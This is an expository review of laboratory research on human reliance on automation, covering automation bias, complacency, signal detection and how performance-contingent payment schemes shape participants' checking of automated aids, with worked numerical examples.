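# Stakes, incentives and accountability in laboratory studies of automation

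## What laboratory participants stand to lose when they miss an automation failure

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people work with technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls processes for them. Pilots supervise automated flight decks, operators monitor power plants, and doctors consult diagnostic software. These systems are right most of the time, and much of the research examines whether the person in charge notices an automation failure, which is an event that the automation misses or gets wrong. Failures at work are rare and can be lethal, so most experiments use computer simulations in laboratories, where the experimenter plants failures and counts how many the participants catch.

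Participants in laboratory studies of automation seldom have much to lose. The stakes of a task are what a person gains or loses depending on how well they perform it. A pilot who misses an automation failure may lose the aircraft, while a student who misses one in a laboratory usually receives the same course credit or fee as a student who misses none. If people check a machine less carefully when mistakes have no consequences for them, these experiments may not show how people treat automation when the consequences are serious.

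### A typical experiment

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described one such experiment, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka set out the procedure in *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center.

Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. Each sat alone in a cubicle and completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. In one quarter of the screen, the student continuously used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. In another, a pink square travelled across a map, and the student pressed one of two buttons whenever it passed a waypoint, marked by a red or blue triangle, as if radioing a position to a control tower. A third quarter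 held four gauges. When one gauge went into its red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge; when three went red together, the student pressed a reset button. The map and the gauges produced 100 events over the eight flights.

The last quarter of the screen was for an automated monitoring aid, which only half of the students had. When an event occurred, the aid displayed a message and recommended a response. It displayed nothing for six of the 100 events, and for six others it displayed a wrong instruction, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Its failure rate, the share of events on which the automation fails, was 12 per cent. The experimenters warned the students in general terms that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Students could therefore check the aid by looking at another part of the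 screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions; one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Over the whole session, the aided students still gave about five more correct responses than the others, because the aid was right on 88 events and they usually did what it recommended.

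On the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing the event, even a wrong one, whereas on the ordinary events only the correct button counted. This lenient scoring helps explain why the unaided students missed almost none of the six but got 16 of the other 88 wrong. It does not affect the comparison between the groups, since the same rule applied to both.

### Errors, bias and trust

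An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as the aided students did on average with 2.44 of the six unannounced events. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction despite available evidence against it. Reliance, the behaviour behind both errors, is following the automation's advice or leaving the automation unchecked. It is not wrong in itself, and it worked well for the students on the 88 ordinary events. Over-reliance is following the automation, or not checking it, when it is wrong and the person could have found out. Verification is looking at the gauges to see whether the aid is right.

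A common explanation for these errors is automation bias, which means using automated cues instead of finding and weighing information oneself. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) apply the term only when evidence against the automation was within reach. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. The students in the monitoring experiment meet the condition because the gauges and the map were on the screen throughout.

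Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person is aware of the evidence and follows the automation anyway. A record of button presses cannot separate the two, because a student who obeyed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and trusted the aid instead. The difference matters when experimenters try to supply stakes. A bonus or a penalty could plausibly persuade someone to look, but it is less obvious that it would change the mind of someone who has looked and still trusts the aid.

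A related term, complacency, means monitoring automation less closely than it needs. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and linked the two through attention. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as the joystick task did for the students. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias, however, does not require competing tasks, since Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in medical work where people had only one task. Skitka uses "complacency" more loosely to mean general slackness, and rules it out as the cause of the omission errors because the unaided students missed so few of the same events.

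None of these terms describes what people think of the automation. A person's stated confidence in it is their trust attitude, which need not match their reliance. The students did not fill in a trust questionnaire, but at the end of the session they estimated how often the aid had notified them of events. Their average estimate was 81 per cent, and the true figure was 94 per cent. As a group, they underrated the aid and over-relied on it. They made the estimates after the flights, so the figures may partly reflect failures they had caught. Other questionnaire answers suggest a factor other than confidence. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (a correlation of .44), and the correlation with commission errors was stronger.

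### What a missed event cost

When a student missed a red gauge, the needle returned to a safe value after ten seconds and the flight continued for its normal length. Skitka describes no bonus for accuracy and no penalty for errors. This arrangement is flat payment, meaning a fixed fee or course credit that does not depend on performance. The miss only slightly lowered the student's score, which the student may never have seen, since Skitka mentions performance feedback only for the two practice trials.

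Students can care about doing well without being paid for it, and these students apparently did. The unaided group had just as little to lose, yet caught nearly all of the six critical events. Both groups reported the same amount of effort.

Good intentions did not lead participants to check the aid, though, even when they were told to. In a second experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students, again for course credit, and varied what they learned beforehand. Some heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, and followed 3.84 of six wrong ones on average. Others heard that they must verify, and followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Only a third version of the training, which also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, clearly reduced the number, to 2.59. That version had no effect on omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction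 on the screen had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. Students faced no penalty for disobeying the order to verify, so the experiment does not show whether the order would have worked with one.

A pilot who misses an automation failure could die, along with the passengers. Lee and See (2004) begin their review, *Trust in automation*, with an Airbus A320 crew who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, then ran aground. The danger may also fall on people other than the operators. Jovchevski and colleagues recall that operators of the American Patriot missile system, acting on its automated threat classification, shot down a British and an American aircraft in the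 2003 Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

Accidents like these show that people can rely too much on automation even when the stakes are very high. They cannot be used to estimate how common over-reliance is, because the list excludes flights on which the crew caught the failure and landed safely.

Simulator experiments with professional pilots have found worrying error rates. Aviation Today reported on pilots who received a false engine-fire message while flying simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Inexperience cannot explain the result, because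 the pilots had training and habits from a job in which errors matter. But they also knew that shutting down a simulated engine endangered nobody, so studying professionals instead of students adds expertise but leaves the immediate stakes about the same.

### Whether trust needs something to lose

One objection to low-stakes experiments rests on the definition of trust. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They take vulnerability from organisational research, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The students faced uncertainty because they could not know when the aid would fail, but it is hard to see what they were vulnerable to. On a strict reading of the definition, their task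 lacked one of the conditions for trust, and any findings about reliance reflected some other state of mind.

The definition matters in practice because participants' behaviour may not reflect their attitude when errors have no consequences. Suppose a participant thinks poorly of an aid, but checking it is tedious and following it carries no risk. The participant will follow it, and an experimenter who sees only the button presses will record high reliance and may infer high trust. If the same participant had something to lose from an error, the same low opinion should lead them to check the gauges. The students' answers fit this account, since they underrated the aid and followed it anyway, but the answers do not confirm it because no group in the experiment had anything to lose.

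Lee and See partly answer this objection. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intention as the step between them, and they list other influences on behaviour, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation. Their account therefore allows for a gap between what people think of an aid and how they use it. *Trust Us*, a paper that sets their definition beside that of Mayer and colleagues, proposes that people form an intention to trust by weighing their attitude of trust against perceived risk. If that is right, the students' attitude towards the aid could be genuine, but with perceived risk close to zero, even weak trust would be enough for them to follow it. The objection then yields a testable prediction that, as perceived risk rises, the people with the least confidence in the automation should be the first to stop relying on it.

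A further reply does not depend on any theory of trust. Both groups of students worked for the same flat payment, so the absence of stakes cannot by itself explain why one group missed 2.44 events and the other 0.18. The aid made the difference, but the comparison cannot rule out that an aid has so large an effect only among people who have nothing to lose.

### What higher stakes could change

The simplest possibility is that students with something to lose would rely less on the automation. They might look at the gauges more often and miss, on average, fewer than 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later tried a version of this by making students accountable for their performance, and other researchers have simulated physical danger.

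However, relying less on an aid is not always better. A student who ignored the aid completely would make no commission errors but, judging by the unaided group, would also give about 11 fewer correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right. The ideal participant follows the aid on those 88 events and overrules its six wrong instructions, which requires telling good output from bad. Lee and See similarly distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, from resolution, which is how finely the person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Higher stakes might make people suspicious of everything the aid displays without making them better at spotting its mistakes. A researcher who counts errors only on the planted failures would mistake that for an improvement.

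Stakes might also alter the differences between experimental conditions, which for many purposes matter more than the error rates. An engineer choosing between two warning displays needs to know which one leads to fewer missed failures. If higher stakes made the users of both displays more careful to the same degree, a low-stakes experiment would still pick the right display. An equal shift was hardly possible in the monitoring experiment, because the unaided students, at 0.18 missed events, had almost no room to improve. Any extra care would have shown up mainly among the aided students and narrowed the gap between the groups. If both displays left room for improvement, the gap could just as well stay the same, widen or reverse.

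## When checking the automation is worth the effort

A participant who checks a gauge briefly neglects the tracking task, and the gauge usually just confirms what the aid has already displayed. Whether the check is worth the interruption depends on the failure rate as much as on the stakes, because when failures are rare, each check has little chance of finding one.

### The value of one check

Let p be the failure rate and L the loss from each missed failure. A person who does not check may still catch a failure, perhaps because something else gives it away, but a person who checks has a better chance. Call the difference between the two chances g. Checking then reduces the expected loss on each event by p × g × L. If a check costs k in time, effort or neglect of other tasks, it pays when

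p × g × L > k

with L and k in the same unit, whether money, points or seconds.

In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed to announce 6 per cent of events (p = 0.06). If a check raises the chance of catching a failure from 60 to 95 per cent (g = 0.35), then pg = 0.021, and checking is worthwhile only when the loss from a missed failure, L, exceeds about 48 times the effort of a check, k. For a check that takes two seconds, a miss must be worse for the person than losing about 95 seconds. If the automation instead fails on one event in a thousand (p = 0.001), L must exceed about 2,860k, and the same check is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than losing about 95 minutes.

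g depends on the person as well as the display. A person with strong automation bias follows the aid even after seeing the contrary evidence, so g is close to zero and looking is wasted effort however large L is.

### Why laboratory stakes and failure rates pull in opposite directions

Experimenters raise p by planting failures far more often than good equipment produces them. At one failure per thousand events, a session of 100 events would contain a failure for only one participant in ten. Frequent failures give participants more reason to check than a worker would have, but flat payment reduces that reason by holding L down. If g and k stay the same, a drop in p from 0.06 to 0.001 makes each check worth a sixtieth as much, so L at work has to be sixty times its laboratory value to make up for it.

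Whether a missed failure does enough harm to justify checking depends on the job. Suppose an office worker uses software that misreads one invoice in a thousand, and a missed error leads to an awkward correction that is 500 times as burdensome as a check. If k is the effort of one check, the expected benefit of checking is 0.001 × 0.35 × 500k, or about 0.18k, so checking is not worth the effort. For a student who would lose a bonus worth only 100 times the effort of a check, at a failure rate of 0.06, the expected benefit is 2.1k, so checking is worthwhile. The student has less to lose than the office worker but more reason to check, because failures are more frequent. For a pilot, a missed failure could be fatal, so a glance at a second instrument would be worthwhile even at failure rates far below one in a thousand.

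A worker's decision to check depends on L, the worker's own loss from a missed failure. A miss may harm a patient or a passenger far more than the worker, so a worker who considers only their own loss will check less than the public would want. An employer can narrow that gap by holding the worker accountable for misses. The employer can also lower k, the effort of checking, for instance by putting the raw reading next to the automated recommendation.

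Checking also tends to be easy in laboratory studies. Skitka's student participants could see the gauges and the map and knew they were accurate. A doctor who doubts diagnostic software may have to order another test and wait for a result that turns out to be ambiguous, which would make k higher and g lower. Studies that vary only the payment do not remove this difference between the laboratory and the workplace.

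### Catching more failures by intervening more often

The inequality works best when a check shows clearly whether the automation is right. Checks are often inconclusive, as when a needle hovers near its red zone or a scan shows a shadow that may be harmless. The person then has to decide how much evidence is enough to overrule the automation. Signal detection theory describes such decisions mathematically, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017) apply it to people working with automated aids in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*.

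In signal detection theory, evidence of a failure tends to be stronger when the automation has failed, but some normal events look worse than some failures. The person sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and intervenes whenever the evidence exceeds it. Intervening is a hit if the automation has failed and a false alarm if it was right. Not intervening is a miss if the automation has failed and a correct rejection if it was right. A payoff matrix lists what the person gains or loses from each outcome.

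When the automation has failed, a person who intervenes gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. When it has not, the same action incurs the cost of a false alarm and forgoes the value of a correct rejection. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the optimal criterion:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

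β is the number of times likelier the evidence must be under a failure than under normal operation before intervening pays. At p = 0.06, with all four payoffs equal, it is 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7, so a person should overrule the automation only on strong evidence. If hits and misses weigh twenty times as much, β falls to about 0.78. The person should then intervene even on evidence slightly more typical of normal operation.

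Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a failure from normal operation. Researchers usually measure it with d′, which equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and Bartlett and McCarley describe 5 as nearly perfect. Payoffs appear in the formula for β but not in the one for d′.

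The table applies these formulas to 1,000 events, 60 of them failures. It assumes that the evidence follows normal distributions with equal variance and that the person always uses the optimal criterion.

| | Equal payoffs, d′ = 2 | Hits and misses weigh 20 times as much, d′ = 2 | Equal payoffs, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal β | 15.7 | 0.78 | 15.7 |
| Failures caught | 21 | 52 | 43 |
| Failures missed | 39 | 8 | 17 |
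| Needless interventions | 8 | 179 | 7 |

Raising the stakes cuts the misses from 39 to 8, although the person is no better at recognising a failure than before. It also adds 171 needless interventions. This is worthwhile if a miss really is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, but not if each intervention means shutting down a healthy engine. Higher sensitivity, shown in the last column, removes more than half of the misses without adding false alarms.

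Stakes can still raise sensitivity (d′) indirectly when they lead participants to read gauges they had been ignoring, which gives them better evidence. Participants who have already studied everything on the screen can only move their criterion. A bonus should therefore improve accuracy most in tasks where participants leave useful information unread.

Bartlett and McCarley's own task gave participants little information that they could skip. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image in which each dot had a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour, and an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time gave them its estimate. The best strategy is to average one's own estimate with the aid's, giving more weight to the more sensitive of the two. Participants fell well short of this, and their performance was closest to that of the two least efficient of the seven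 strategies that the researchers modelled. The 40 people in the first experiment each received ten Australian dollars for the session, so the result doesn't show whether a financial incentive would have made them combine the two sources better.

People also may not move their criterion as far as they should. If the two colours are equally common, the optimal β for answering "blue" is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.08, when the aid answers "blue", and about 13.3 when it answers "orange". In earlier experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review, people shifted towards the aid's answer, but by less than the theory requires. If they respond as weakly to payoffs as to reliability, a bonus large enough to justify lowering β from 15.7 to 0.78 would move them only part of the way.

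Such shifts are also weak evidence about how people decide. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy of often agreeing with the aid will look like a change of criterion, even if the person ignores the aid on some trials and defers to it completely on others.

### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

Checking takes attention away from other tasks, so even a person who monitors as well as possible will miss some failures. For example, an operator might have to steer while watching a gauge that signals failures by turning red for ten seconds at unpredictable moments. Looking every ten seconds would catch every failure, but it may disrupt steering so much that looking every twenty seconds is the best compromise. The operator will then miss half of the failures without being careless.

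Moray and Inagaki used this reasoning in 2000 to criticise research on complacency. They argued that operators are complacent only if they sample the display less often than an optimal monitor would. To show complacency, a researcher has to calculate the optimal sampling rate and measure how often the operator looked; counting missed failures is not enough. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety company Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the word blames the operator for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If a designer hides the raw reading behind three menus, checking it takes more effort (a higher k), and operators who stop opening the menus may be responding sensibly.

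Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate such a standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned costs to the ways participants could divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it at a higher cost than the model's optimum, which fits the usual account of complacency. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacent participants should have become less efficient as the automation continued to work well, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

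Their model also gave the same optimal strategy whatever the reliability of the automation. This is compatible with the inequality, in which a lower p makes checking less valuable, if the loss from a missed failure is large enough. With g = 0.35 and L = 100k, checking is worthwhile only when the failure rate is above about 3 per cent, so an aid that fails on 12 per cent of events warrants the same checking as one that fails on 40 per cent.

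The weakness of this approach is that, under flat payment, the optimal sampling rate depends on values of L and k that the researcher chooses afterwards. Participants receive no payoff matrix, so one who samples less often than the researcher's optimum may be monitoring badly, or may simply care less about the automated task than the researcher assumed. Paying participants according to a published payoff matrix would reduce this ambiguity, though they may still care about things the matrix omits.

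The same payoffs also determine whether a person should be monitoring for faults at all. Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* analyses that choice by expected value. The analysis requires the miss and false alarm rates of both the human and the automation, the prior probability of a fault and the payoffs for correct and incorrect decisions. Suppose faults occur on 6 per cent of occasions. The automation misses 10 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal occasions, while a human misses 5 per cent and raises false alarms on 6 per cent. The human's advantage on misses is worth 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.003, and the automation's advantage on false alarms is worth 0.94 × 0.05, or 0.047. With equal payoffs, the automation should do the monitoring. If hits and misses weigh twenty times as much and accuracy stays the same, the human's advantage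 rises to 0.06 and the human should do it.

Definitions of misuse differ on whether they consider such payoffs. Bartlett and McCarley describe it as a tendency to act on an aid's judgments uncritically. Dzindolet and colleagues count reliance on automation as misuse only if the losses exceed the gains. A student who follows an aid without checking it, in a task where errors have no consequences, misuses it by the first definition but may not by the second. Like the first definition, the usual laboratory measure of over-reliance ignores payoffs. It counts wrong instructions that the participant could have detected, whether or not detecting them was worth the effort. High over-reliance in an unpaid experiment may therefore be a reasonable response to the task, in which case it should fall when L rises. If it reflects an inability to monitor well, higher stakes should make much less difference.

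### Unpaid checking and misjudged failure rates

Participants on flat payment still check the automation, so L must include more than money. Skitka's students, who took part for course credit, noticed more than half of the unannounced events. Some people are conscientious about any task they have agreed to do. Others find the task interesting or want to please the experimenter, particularly if the instructions hint that the study is about catching the aid's mistakes. All of them find a miss unpleasant, which puts L above zero even without a financial incentive.

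These motives make it harder to generalise from the laboratory, because people may not have them at work. Conscientious people are probably conscientious in a control room too, but a wish to please the experimenter ends with the session. The motives also make the inequality hard to refute, because any amount of checking fits some private value of L. Predictions about how checking changes are easier to test. If an experimenter raises L and keeps p, g and k constant, checking should increase or stay the same, and a reliable decrease would count against the model.

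The inequality also assumes that people know p, and at work they can easily get it wrong. When automation fails on one event in a thousand, a worker has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure in the first 500 events. Going by that experience, the worker would estimate that the automation never fails and that no check is worth making. In a laboratory with a failure rate of 6 per cent, the chance of seeing no failure in even 50 events is under 5 per cent. But people learn only from failures that they notice, so someone who doesn't check the automation will count some of its failures as successes and become even less inclined to check.

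Aerossurance describes a railway case, not involving automation, in which people seem to have judged a risk from a single success. Near Doncaster in 2015, a team of track workers walked back from a site while trains were running, without first having the line blocked, and narrowly escaped an accident. They had made the same walk safely earlier that day and assumed they could do it again. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. The same article reports that the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing that word with two questions, whether people perceived the risk and, if they did, whether they tolerated it. In terms of the inequality, a person may have underestimated p, or may have known p and still judged the expected loss too small to justify the effort. A bonus addresses the second problem more directly, because a person who believes p is zero has no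 reason to check, however high the stakes are.

Underestimating p does not seem to explain the students' behaviour, however. Their average estimate implied that the aid had left 19 per cent of events unannounced, about three times the true share. At that rate, with g still at 0.35, checking would be worth the effort once L exceeded about 15k. Their estimate therefore gave them more reason to check than the true rate did, although they made it only after the flights.

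People may not multiply probabilities by losses when deciding whether to check. Bartlett and McCarley discuss probability matching, in which a person follows an aid about as often as it is right. Earlier studies found it in tasks where participants could not see the raw data behind the aid's advice. Probability matching reduces accuracy. If an aid is right 93 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person who always follows it will also be right 93 per cent of the time, but one who contradicts it on a random 7 per cent of questions will be right only about 87 per cent of the time. Probability matching depends on how reliable the aid appears, not on the size of the loss, so a person who decided when to check in this way would check as often for a large bonus as for none.

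## How participants are paid and what each scheme rewards

Experimenters who want participants to lose something when they miss an automation failure usually tie pay to performance. These performance-contingent schemes differ in what they reward, and under some of them participants earn the most by following the automation without checking it.

Suppose an aid handles 100 events and gets six wrong. A follower, who always does what the aid recommends, gives 94 correct responses and misses all six failures. A checker catches three of the failures but overrides five good outputs, and so gives 92 correct responses. A sceptic overrides the aid every time and is correct only on the six failures.

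| Payment scheme | Follower | Checker | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $9 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 10 cents per correct response | $9.40 | $9.20 | $0.60 |
| $10, less $1 per missed failure | $4.00 | $7.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 cents per correct response, less $1 per missed failure | $3.40 | $6.20 | $0.60 |
| $9 for 90 or more correct responses | $9.00 | $9.00 | nothing |

### Flat fees and accuracy bonuses

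A flat payment rewards participants only for finishing. If the task is self-paced, as online tasks often are, someone who accepts every recommendation and finishes in half the time doubles their hourly rate. Skitka's simulated flights had a fixed length, so her students could not finish sooner by skipping the gauges.

In the example, a bonus for each correct response pays the follower 20 cents more than the checker, who gained 30 cents from the three failures but lost 50 cents on the five needless overrides. Even a perfect checker would earn only 60 cents more than the follower. An ordinary accuracy bonus can therefore reward the over-reliance that the experimenter wants to measure.

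Fining participants for every wrong answer still leaves the follower earning more than the checker. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of how researchers pay people in studies of decisions made with AI, quotes one study that paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. At those rates the follower would earn $4.58 and the checker $4.44. The fine is the same for a missed failure and a needless override, so the follower loses less by making fewer errors overall.

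Effort tilts the balance further. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, modelled a person who sees an AI system's advice and either accepts it or works out the answer alone. Working alone costs effort k, while a correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one incurs a penalty, whichever way the person reached it. The person does best to accept the advice whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − k/(reward + penalty)

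Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and a participant would give up 2 cents to avoid the effort of working alone. The participant should then accept advice that is up to 20 percentage points less accurate than their own answers, because 2 cents is a fifth of the 10 cents at stake. Someone who would be right 85 per cent of the time alone should therefore accept advice that is right 70 per cent of the time. With a $1 penalty for every wrong answer, the acceptable gap would shrink to about 2 percentage points, and working alone would be the better choice.

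Holstein and colleagues propose a different correction, which is to pay extra for correct answers that people reach on their own. In their model, a bonus equal to k divided by the person's own chance of being right exactly cancels the effect of effort. In the example that would be about 2.4 cents. They compared three versions of this pay on 30 image-classification tasks, all with a maximum of £1.80:

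- The baseline paid 6p per correct answer.
- A static bonus paid 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to work alone.
- A dynamic bonus paid 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for working alone, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

The static bonus also rewarded participants for working alone on images where the AI was more accurate. Holstein and colleagues report that it led participants to sacrifice accuracy for the bonus.

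### Deductions and payoff matrices

A deduction for each missed failure targets over-reliance more directly. With a $1 deduction added to the bonus of 10 cents per correct response, the checker now earns more than the follower, $6.20 compared with $3.40. Any deduction above about 7 cents would put the checker ahead.

Without a bonus for correct responses, however, the sceptic earns the most under the same deduction. The sceptic misses no failures and keeps the whole $10, although 94 of the 100 responses are wrong.

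A full payoff matrix avoids both extremes because needless overrides reduce participants' earnings, as misses do. The combined scheme in the fourth row of the table is a simple example, which pays 10 cents for a hit or a correct rejection, pays nothing for a false alarm and deducts $1 for a miss. Participants should override the aid under the plain accuracy bonus only when they think it more likely wrong than right, but under the combined scheme they should do so whenever they put the chance of a failure above about 8 per cent.

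The experimenter therefore decides how suspicious participants should be to earn the most. If the payoff matrix is meant to represent a workplace, its ratio of losses should resemble the one workers there face. A matrix that makes misses 11 times as important as false alarms might suit a chemical reactor alarm but exaggerate the stakes of checking invoices.

Some experimenters ask participants to state a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that the aid is wrong, instead of choosing between two responses. They can then use a proper scoring rule, under which participants maximise their expected pay by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, a common example, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the aid is wrong and 0 if it is right. A participant who believes the chance is 30 per cent and reports it has an expected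 penalty of 0.21, while reporting zero would raise it to 0.30.

### Thresholds and prizes

A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum to anyone who reaches a given score. One study that Kaur and colleagues quote paid $1 for completing the task and another $5 for accuracy above 65 per cent. A participant whose aid was right 94 per cent of the time could collect such a bonus by always following the aid, and would earn nothing more by catching its failures. If the threshold were 95 correct responses out of 100, a participant who always followed the aid would just miss it and would have a strong reason to find one failure. But a participant who had already made six errors could no longer reach the threshold and would have no financial reason to keep trying.

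A prize for the best performer rewards finishing ahead of other people rather than scoring as high as possible on average. If 20 participants compete for one prize, with ties settled by lot, and 19 of them always follow the aid, the remaining participant has a 5 per cent chance of winning by doing the same. Overriding the aid once, at random, gives that participant a 6 per cent chance of hitting a failure and winning outright with 95 correct responses. The gamble lowers their expected score but improves their chance of the prize. An experimenter could easily mistake this for distrust of the automation.

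### A payoff matrix in the laboratory

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey reported an alarm experiment with a fully specified payoff matrix. Fifty-six participants played control-room operators in a simulated chemical plant. As containers of finished product passed a control station, a light turned red if the alarm system classified the contents as faulty and green otherwise. Participants decided whether to repair each container while also ordering chemicals, which required them to subtract the amount available from the amount required and send the result.

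| | Faulty container | Good container |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | +2 points | −2 points |
| Leave alone | −2 points | +2 points |

Wiczorek and Manzey awarded 1.5 points for each correct order. They set the point values after analysing how long the two tasks took, so that participants would treat the tasks as equally important. Everyone received €7 plus a bonus of up to €8, and the average total was €13.10.

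The alarm system detected 80 per cent of faulty containers but also raised an alarm for 40 per cent of good ones. The experimenters varied how many containers were faulty to create five conditions, in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were correct. Participants could not inspect the containers themselves. If 30 per cent of alarms are correct, repairing after every alarm loses an average of 0.8 points per alarm, and ignoring every alarm gains 0.8. Participants therefore earn the most by ignoring all alarms when fewer than half are correct and obeying all of them when more than half are.

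Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, analysed individual strategies in what appears to be the same group of 56 people. Where 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were correct, 16 of 21 participants obeyed almost all of them. Where half or fewer were correct, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms, another 16 obeyed only some, and three obeyed nearly all. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring unreliable alarms a rational choice in this task, though not a safe one. The payoff matrix penalised a missed fault and a needless repair equally, whereas a missed fault might do far more harm in a real plant.

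In a second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not send orders. When only 10 per cent of alarms were correct, participants still checked almost all of them, which seems to have lowered their scores. There were about 42 alarms in a block of 100 containers, and participants made the right decision on 98 per cent of them. Ignoring every alarm would have been right 90 per cent of the time, so checking gained them about 13 points. But across the three conditions with the least reliable alarms, participants who could check sent about 14 fewer orders per block than those in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points.

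Participants who saw alarms that were 90 per cent correct faced the same 10 per cent risk of error if they did not check, and the same penalty, but their most common response was to repair the container without checking. They apparently regarded leaving a faulty container as worse than repairing a good one, although the payoff matrix penalised both errors equally. The matrix was published and backed by real money, but it did not fully determine what participants were trying to achieve. The pattern hardly changed in a third experiment, in which Manzey and colleagues lengthened each check to about 14 seconds.

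### Knowing the rule

A bonus can influence only participants who know what earns it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, hold that researchers can call participants' decisions biased only if the participants were told how responses would be scored. Otherwise, participants will guess different rules, and the researcher cannot tell a poor decision from one that is good under the rule the participant guessed.

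Participants also need enough information to work out the best response, including how often the events occur and how the aid's output relates to them. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

They add that researchers should judge decisions by the same rule that determines pay. An experimenter who pays for overall accuracy and then grades participants on the six planted failures breaks this requirement, because the follower does better on overall accuracy but worse on those failures. Proper scoring rules are an exception because honest reporting is the best strategy under all of them, so a researcher can pay for stated probabilities under one such rule and evaluate them under another.

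Experimenters can test whether participants understood the scheme. Kaur and colleagues describe a study in which participants learned about the rewards in a tutorial and answered a question about them in a comprehension test. In another study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough evaluations, then paid everyone the bonus. The announced rule matters more for behaviour during the session than the rule used to calculate the final payment.

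### Feedback, losses and competing tasks

Feedback after each event, such as "−$1" for a missed failure, can make the stakes vivid. The participant also learns from it that the aid has just failed. A group that sees its losses may therefore check more because it has money at stake or because it has learned the true failure rate. An experimenter can separate these explanations by telling an unpaid group about the same failures.

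Wiczorek and Manzey avoided much of this problem by teaching participants about the alarm system beforehand. During a practice block of 100 containers, a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision. In the main blocks, participants received no feedback until the end of each block, when they saw their overall score.

Deductions can exceed earnings. Under the combined scheme, if the aid failed on ten of 100 events, the follower would owe the experimenter $1. Few experimenters would collect it, so in practice losses stop at zero or at a guaranteed base payment. A participant who has reached that floor and sees no prospect of rising above it has nothing more to lose, and is in effect on flat payment for the rest of the session.

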